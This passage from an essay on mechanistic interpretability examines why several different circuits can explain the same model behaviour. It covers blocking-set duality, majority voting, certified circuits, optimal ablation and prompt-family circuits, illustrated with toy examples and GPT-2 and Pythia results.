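Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, carry the result over to circuits. They call a set of components a *blocking set* if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. They prove that a smallest hitting set of all blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and that a smallest hitting set of all faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set. The proof requires faithfulness to be *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

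Monotonicity can fail under zero ablation. Hadad and colleagues give this small network as an example:

$$\text{output} = v_1 - v_2 + v_3$$

For inputs x between 0 and 1, each of the three components equals x, so the output is also x. Keeping only v₃ gives x, so {v₃} is a valid circuit. Keeping v₁ as well gives 2x, so the larger circuit fails.

The duality fails too. Removing any one component from the full network changes the output, so the minimal flipping sets are {v₁}, {v₂} and {v₃}. If the duality held, the only minimal circuit would contain all three components, but v₁ alone is a valid circuit, and so is v₃ alone. A search that removes one component at a time would stop immediately and return the whole network.

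Real language models have components like v₂, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the logit of the correct name. So we can't assume monotonicity for a single fixed corruption, although it holds for the gate, where no component counteracts the others.

With input features, Ignatiev and colleagues get monotonicity for free. Their sufficient sets have to work for *all* values of the other features, so fixing one more feature only removes cases that the set had already passed. Hadad and colleagues obtain something similar for circuits with a stricter test:

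- The circuit must match the full model, within a tolerance, on every input in some region.
- It must do so with every set of replacement activations that inputs from a second region can produce, and the second region must include the first.
- If we take some components' activations from one input in the second region and the rest from another, some single input in that region must produce the same combination.

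The last condition looks hard to meet in a transformer. If two heads both signal which name is repeated, no ordinary prompt will make one signal "John" and the other "Mary". The stricter test also measures something different, because it covers a range of corruptions instead of one.

If faithfulness were monotonic in GPT-2, the duality would help explain one result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The full model failed when it lost any two of three particular edges, so every valid circuit would have to contain at least two of them. All 20 circuits in that study contained all three. But those tests used zero ablation, so a circuit without these edges might still work even though the full model fails without them.

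Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on small vision models with 8 to 72 components. For 50 images of handwritten digits, they collected blocking sets of up to three neurons and computed the smallest hitting set. Finding this set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can handle it in practice. The size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs, a simpler search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists, though there may be others of the same size.

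### Do circuits have to describe a real mechanism?

Someone could object that counterfactuals and circuits serve different purposes. A counterfactual may only have to guide action, and two different pieces of advice can both be good. A circuit is supposed to describe how the model works, so two circuits that disagree can't both be right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports this premise about circuits. It describes the explanations that researchers in the field look for as causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they concern what actually happens inside the model.

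In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine this objection using *explanatory pluralism*, the view in philosophy of science that several explanations of one thing can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. For example, a description of a program's purpose doesn't conflict with a description of its code. Méloux and colleagues rule out such harmless cases by holding the goal and the way of simplifying fixed. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

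A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), contained 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logic gates.

The best reply is that two circuits conflict only if the claims made about them conflict. "A and C are enough" and "B and C are enough" are both true of the gate, and we can combine them into "either A or B, together with C". The two claims conflict only if someone adds that one of the circuits is the *only* place where the model computes the answer. Méloux and colleagues' second kind of incompatibility therefore seems too broad, unless researchers also make that claim.

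Different algorithms are harder to reconcile. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we set the threshold for "on" at 0.5, and an AND gate if we set it at 1.5. Both thresholds fit the activations, but they give conflicting accounts of what the rest of the network uses the neuron for.

Another problem with the objection is that counterfactuals also state facts about the model, which is why an applicant can use one to contest a decision.

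### Can interventions show that two circuits are equivalent?

Another possible difference is that experiments on two circuits could show that they do the same thing, in which case it may not matter which one researchers report. No experiment could show that earning more and paying off debts are the same explanation.

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same experiment. Méloux and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its intermediate variables to some neurons. The researcher then sets a variable and its matched neurons to the values they would have on another input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

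As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The problem may therefore be milder in models that perform many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

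So an intervention can show that two circuits differ, but circuits that pass the same interventions may still use different algorithms. In the gate, disabling A, then B, then both would show that each can stand in for the other, but not whether they compute their values in the same way.

The difference from counterfactual explanations still matters for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know which failures the model can withstand may treat A and B as interchangeable. A loan applicant can't do the same with £12,000 of extra income and three fewer debts, because one may be much harder for her to achieve than the other, even though either would get her the loan.

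### What could rank circuits?

With a suitable cost function, we can also rank an applicant's counterfactuals according to her aims. It is less clear what criterion we could use to rank {A, C} against {B, C}.

Researchers usually prefer the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose six components jointly compute x₂. It has five minimal circuits. One is a single component that passes x₂ through, and the other four are pairs of components that reconstruct x₂ from x₁ and whether the inputs differ. Choosing by size would favor the single component. But Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments sparsity couldn't single out one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging mechanistic explanations, calls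 the right measure of simplicity an open question.

The best reply is that researchers have aims too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to use it for, such as making crude interventions, guaranteeing the model's performance or satisfying their curiosity.

These aims favour different sets of components. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs a flipping set, so {C} is more useful than either circuit. Someone who wants a guarantee should prefer a circuit that stays faithful across a range of replacement activations. In Hadad and colleagues' tests, only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation stayed faithful across such a range, depending on the dataset. All the circuits that they certified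 as robust stayed faithful, and they were about the same size as the others. Robustness can therefore distinguish between circuits of similar size, although certifying one circuit in the largest network took about 90 minutes on average.

Stating the aim can also settle disputes. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. The method's defenders replied partly that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. This is a good answer for someone who wants control, but not for someone who wants to know how the model normally works. That person has no agreed way to rank {A, C} and {B, C}, and would learn more from being told that C needs either A or B than from being given only the better of the two.

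## Do diversity and aggregation help with circuits?

Researchers who find several circuits for one task can merge them into one, or look for more and report them all. They can also try to find a replacement value so well justified that nobody has to choose a corruption. Whether these approaches help depends on which mistakes they prevent.

### What would count as help

Three mistakes matter most here:

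- claiming two mechanisms when two circuits are interchangeable selections from one
- reporting a circuit that would have come out differently on a fresh sample of prompts
- predicting wrongly what happens when someone intervenes in a new way, for instance with a corruption that played no part in the search

The gate (A or B) and C illustrates the last one. A researcher who knows only the circuit {A, C} will predict that disabling A stops the behaviour, but B keeps it going.

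Stability is the easiest criterion to meet and the least informative by itself, because a method that always returned the whole model, or always returned an empty circuit, would be perfectly stable.

### Combining the gate's two circuits

There are three obvious ways to combine {A, C} and {B, C}:

| Keep the components that appear in | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| every circuit | {C} | 0 |
| more than half of the circuits | {C} | 0 |
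| at least one circuit | {A, B, C} | 1 |

The intersection and the majority vote both give a circuit that doesn't work. The union works but isn't minimal. It also doesn't show that A, B and C are alternatives, because we would get the same union if the model needed all three together.

Chance can also change the result of a majority vote. If six of ten searches return {A, C} and four return {B, C}, the vote gives {A, C}, which is valid but omits B.

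Suppose one of the ten searches also picks up an irrelevant component N. Voting removes N, as intended, but the same rule removes B, which is a real alternative. The individual counts, one for N and four for B, don't show this difference. The full list of circuits does, because every circuit contains exactly one of A and B. Counting components one at a time discards this information, just as feature importances discarded the combinations of changes that would get someone a loan.

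Voting across different contrasts is harder to defend than combining the gate's two circuits, which both explain the same contrast. In the invented model with output 3P + 2D + M, the circuit was {P, D, M} under zeros, and {D} and {M} under the two corrupted prompts. D and M each appear in two of the three circuits, so the vote selects {D, M}. This circuit has a superfluous component under either corrupted prompt and scores only 0.5 under zeros, so it is wrong for all three contrasts.

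### Voting in Pythia models

Majority voting can work better on real circuits than on the gate. In the copying task, the edges that appeared in at least three of five conditions accounted for almost all of the performance, while those that appeared in all five did much worse. Makou and colleagues found the same on subject-verb agreement, where the edges shared by most conditions recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Enough edges recur across conditions in these models for the majority to contain at least one complete route to the answer.

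The edges that voting discards look mostly like noise. In the copying task, edges found in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy on their own. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three samples for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges found in all five conditions.

Makou and colleagues tested for separate mechanisms for rare and common words by starting with the edges shared by all conditions, adding the edges specific to one condition, and measuring the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the condition that the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The added edges therefore help about equally in all conditions, which is good evidence against separate mechanisms. However, the test probably added every edge outside the shared set, not just those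 found in a single condition as the paper describes, because the gain equals the whole gap in accuracy between the shared edges and the complete circuit in every model.

This study also comes closest to testing aggregation under a corruption that the search hadn't used. Under resampling, which the search used, there was a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the edges' own condition. Under zero ablation the advantage was at most 1.2 points, and Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling had probably created it. The evidence for this conclusion is weak for the larger models. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models barely worked, and adding the edges improved them by less than half a point on any condition. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant.

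Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them return. They report that a majority vote over three samples raised accuracy by about five points, but in a summary table in the same paper they attribute that gain to the union. The discrepancy matters because a union has more edges and would be expected to score higher. Repeating the search also takes a lot of compute. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, and they recommend five searches for models with a billion or more parameters.

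### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn voting into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They start with any existing circuit discovery method and a *concept dataset*, which is a set of inputs that share a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, 60% in the main experiments on images. Do this 1,000 times to get 1,000 smaller datasets.
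2. Run the discovery method on each of them.
3. For each component, count the share of runs that selected it.
4. If the share is above a threshold, 95% in those experiments, the component is *certified in*. If more than 95% of the runs left it out, it is *certified out*. Otherwise the method *abstains*.
5. Build the circuit from the components that are certified in.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, the certificate covers up to

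$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

edits. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 this gives r = 1.

The formula holds because each run deletes any given photograph with probability 0.6. If someone replaces one photograph, the discovery method receives the same data as before in the runs that delete it, so the edit can affect at most 40% of the runs. A component with a share above 95% therefore keeps a share above 55%, still a majority.

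Anani and colleagues state the result more strongly, as a guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the discovery method always selects a component unless one misleading photograph is present. On the original dataset, the component's share is 100%. If we add the photograph, its share falls to 60%, which is still a majority, but a second run of the whole procedure would abstain on the component and leave it out of the circuit.

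### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate does not cover a change of corruption scheme, because it holds the discovery method fixed and the scheme is part of the method. If we instead treat each corrupted prompt as part of its example, a new scheme replaces every example at once, but the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report is 59 edits. At that radius, the formula requires each run to delete about 99% of the dataset.

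The certificate also does not show whether the circuit works. Suppose half of the runs on the gate select {A, C} and the other half select {B, C}. The method certifies C, abstains on A and B, and returns {C}, which is stable but does not work. "Certified out" means only that the search reliably omits a component. For example, if the data favour A slightly, so that 97% of the runs select it, the method certifies A in and B out, although B would work just as well in A's place.

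Abstention still has an advantage over an ordinary vote, because it separates components that the runs disagree about from those they consistently reject. When the runs are evenly split, A and B both go on the abstention list, which would be a good place to look for alternatives. Anani and colleagues instead discard the components on the list. In a circuit for digital watches, the neurons they discarded mostly responded to hands and wrists, which they regard as spurious. That is reasonable if the circuit should represent the concept of a watch. But if it should describe how the model recognises watches, and the model relies on wrists, discarding those neurons leaves out part of the explanation.

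### How well certified circuits work

The experiments produced smaller circuits that worked at least as well as the usual ones, meaning those found by the same discovery method without certification. Size is the share of the model's components or edges included in the circuit. The image results below come from ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, and the language results from GPT-2 small.

| Test | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, certified | Size, usual | Size, certified |
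|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Indirect objects | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

In the greater-than task, a model continues "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" and has to choose a later year.

The full model gets only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, while a circuit gets 94%. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, which tests a crocodile circuit only on crocodiles. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would therefore score 100%. Removing the components that recognise other things makes "crocodile" a likelier answer, whether or not the remaining components are a good account of how the model recognises crocodiles. The language results don't have this problem, and the gain there is in circuit size.

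Certification also made circuits more stable on new data. When Anani and colleagues repeated the discovery on different kinds of photographs of the same objects, the certified circuits generally overlapped with their original versions more than the usual circuits did. This is evidence for the second kind of help, and it goes beyond the single edit that the certificate covers. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run, because the 1,000 runs can share most of their calculations.

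### One best replacement value

Voting leaves the corruption as it was. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle it instead. They ask how well the model could possibly do without a component, and replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;a),\,M(x)\bigr)$$

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart these two outputs are. The average is over the task's prompts.

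The argument for this depends on distinguishing two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, or a combination of signals the model has never processed. Resampling spoofed the model in the earlier example about athletes, where the new activations carried the name of the wrong sport. Li and Janson hold that a component's importance should reflect deletion only. If two constants both delete all of the component's information about the prompt, but one does more harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

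In a small invented example, a component takes the value −1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The model outputs the square of this value, so the correct outputs are 1 and 9. The loss is the squared error.

| Replacement | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Mean (1) | 1 | 32 |
| Value from a random prompt | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Best constant (√5, about 2.24) | 5 | 16 |

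On this view, a loss of 16 comes from not knowing which kind of prompt it is, and any loss above 16 comes from spoofing. No replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses of several constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

Most of the loss that the older methods measured came from spoofing. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also closer to the ranking from a carefully designed corrupted prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

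The gap persisted for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best indirect-object circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best one under corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under means and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave by far the lowest loss on the greater-than task. Its definition guarantees that it never does worse than means or resampling on the same circuit, so those comparisons are weaker evidence than the one with corrupted prompts. Corrupted-prompt replacements depend on the prompt, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

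Li and Janson also compared circuits found by search with those that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older ablations, a smaller circuit could have 70% to 85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss on the indirect-object task and 42% less on the greater-than task. They count this in favour of optimal ablation because it agrees with the careful manual work. That assumes the manual circuits are right, which the disagreement between circuits puts in doubt.

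### Does the best constant remove the choice?

Optimal ablation removes the choice between zeros, means and resampling, but researchers still have to decide which prompts count as the task, how to measure the loss, and whether to use one constant per component or a separate one for each connection. Li and Janson use one constant per component. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds good constants but doesn't guarantee the best ones.

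The set of prompts matters most. If all the prompts for the gate are clean, A, B and C are always 1. The best constant for each is then 1, and an empty circuit reproduces the model perfectly. As under mean ablation, information that never varies across the prompts looks unimportant. The contrast between clean and corrupted prompts now depends on which prompts the task includes.

Now suppose half of the prompts are clean and half are corrupted, so the three components are either all 1 or all 0. If we keep only C and fix A at 1, the output is always right. It is also always right if we keep only A and fix B at 0 and C at 1, and the same is true of keeping only B. The gate now has three minimal circuits instead of two, each with one component. {C}, the result of the vote, failed before but is now valid. Optimal ablation can therefore change which circuits are valid without leaving only one.

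The best constant for a component also depends on which other components we keep. We fixed A at 1 when we kept C, but we would have to fix it at 0 if we kept only B. ACDC would have to re-optimise the constants for every candidate circuit, which is too slow. Li and Janson therefore built a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants together.

Later benchmarks and methods have mostly kept the older replacements. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG, which works from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, has the best average performance on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In their own work, they compare resampling, zeros and means. Anani and colleagues test their image circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to zero. Optimal ablation would be a natural extra test of whether a circuit survives a corruption it wasn't found with.

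### Looking for different circuits on purpose

A diversity requirement for circuits, such as the penalty for reusing edges in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, works like the one in DiCE. A search with this requirement would find {A, C} and then {B, C} in the gate. This helps with the third kind of mistake, because a researcher who has seen both circuits won't expect the behaviour to stop when A fails.

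A search that rewards low overlap may make the first kind of mistake more likely, because it will find circuits with few edges in common where it can, and these look like different mechanisms. Circuits differ usefully when they predict different results for interventions. Two circuits that differ in 95% of their edges but make the same predictions are like the explanations "£12,000 more income" and "£100,000 more income" for the loan applicant.

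### One circuit for each family of prompts

Another way to report several circuits is to group the prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) find a separate circuit for every prompt, group the circuits by similarity, and choose one to represent each group.

Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attends where it does. For a head that attends from one word to another, ACC++ splits the incoming information into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction. It removes the most influential contributions one by one until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the attention. ACC++ then repeats this process for the heads that sent those signals, working back from the answer to the start of the model.

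This method needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt, but it still involves a choice of corruption, because removing a contribution amounts to setting it to zero. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for doing so is a heuristic. In addition, the method doesn't trace an MLP's signal back to its causes.

One experiment used indirect-object prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller groups that followed the wording. How the circuits group therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

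The two GPT-2 families share an important head, which copies the right name to the output, but it receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four other heads mark it with a signal that another language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal can't pick it out, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. An edge that looks the same in two circuits can therefore carry different information. The descriptions are tentative, because the model that wrote them also judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description.

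The representative of a family is the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others in it. It is always a circuit that the method found, whereas a vote can produce one that the method did not find. For the gate, this rule would return {A, C} or {B, C} but never {C}.

Averaging over families can go badly wrong. Suppose the model uses A and C for one template and B and C for another, and a fourth component, D, makes a moderate but dispensable contribution to both:

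| Component | Score, first template | Score, second template | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Keeping the two components with the highest averages gives {C, D}, which works for neither template. Keeping the top two for each template separately gives {A, C} and {B, C}, each of which works for its own template.

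Wu and colleagues, who also found that circuits separate by template, argue that we have no principled rule for deciding which templates belong together. They suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would fit Franco's families, but it assumes that each prompt has only one circuit. If A and B are interchangeable, the definition could split one task in two arbitrarily. They also make a more modest suggestion that avoids this problem. The more similar the circuits for different templates are, the more confident we can be that an intervention based on them will work on a template we haven't tried.

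### A table of circuits and transfer scores

A family of circuits still needs a transfer test, because Franco and colleagues show that the circuits differ but not that each one fails on the other family's prompts. The results would fit naturally in a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each condition.

In a small example from Pythia-160M, Makou and colleagues found one circuit for their usual copying task and another for a version without the ten unrelated words in the middle. The overlap between the circuits was 0.54.

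| | Accuracy without unrelated words | Accuracy with unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without them | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with them | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The table suggests that there is one mechanism, since each circuit does nearly as well on the other version of the task, although the overlap alone might suggest two. The circuit found with the unrelated words does better on both versions, so someone who wants a single circuit should report that one and needn't average the two. In the small transformers with two separate rules, by contrast, circuits were 99.9% accurate on the rule they came from and 57.7% accurate on the other, so merging them would mix two mechanisms.

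The table can distinguish these cases, which a single averaged circuit can't, so it is the best protection here against false claims of distinct mechanisms. It needs more columns for the other two kinds of help: fresh samples of prompts, and corruptions that test the same question but weren't used in the search. The comparison of four corruptions in ESM-3 had columns for such unused corruptions. Since {A, C} and {B, C} both pass every transfer test on the gate, the table should also record what happens when we disable A alone, B alone, and both together.

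### Proposals that rest on analogy

On real networks, researchers have tested majority votes, certification, optimal ablation, low-overlap searches and circuits for prompt families, though mostly with small models and a few simple tasks. Other remedies from explainable AI have obvious counterparts for circuits, but there is no comparable evidence on whether they work.

Argumentative ensembling is one aggregation method we could apply to circuits. We could treat each circuit and its prompts as an argument, say that two circuits conflict if either fails on the other's prompts, and return the largest set without conflicts. This would keep both copying circuits but only one of the two rules. The discarded rule is also a real mechanism, so for circuits it would be better to report all the conflict-free sets.

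A version of DiCE that rewards circuits for making different predictions, instead of for having different edges, is also only an idea so far. Makou and colleagues suggest that future work could search for a circuit under several conditions at once, or use Bayesian methods that would return a probability distribution over circuits.

Certification could also cover the choice of corruption. Each clean prompt could have several corrupted partners that remove the same information, such as "Alice" and "Susan" in place of the second "John", and the random deletions could apply to the partners as well as the prompts. A component that survived would then not depend on one particular name. Partners that remove different information would need separate runs, or the vote would again mix answers to different questions.
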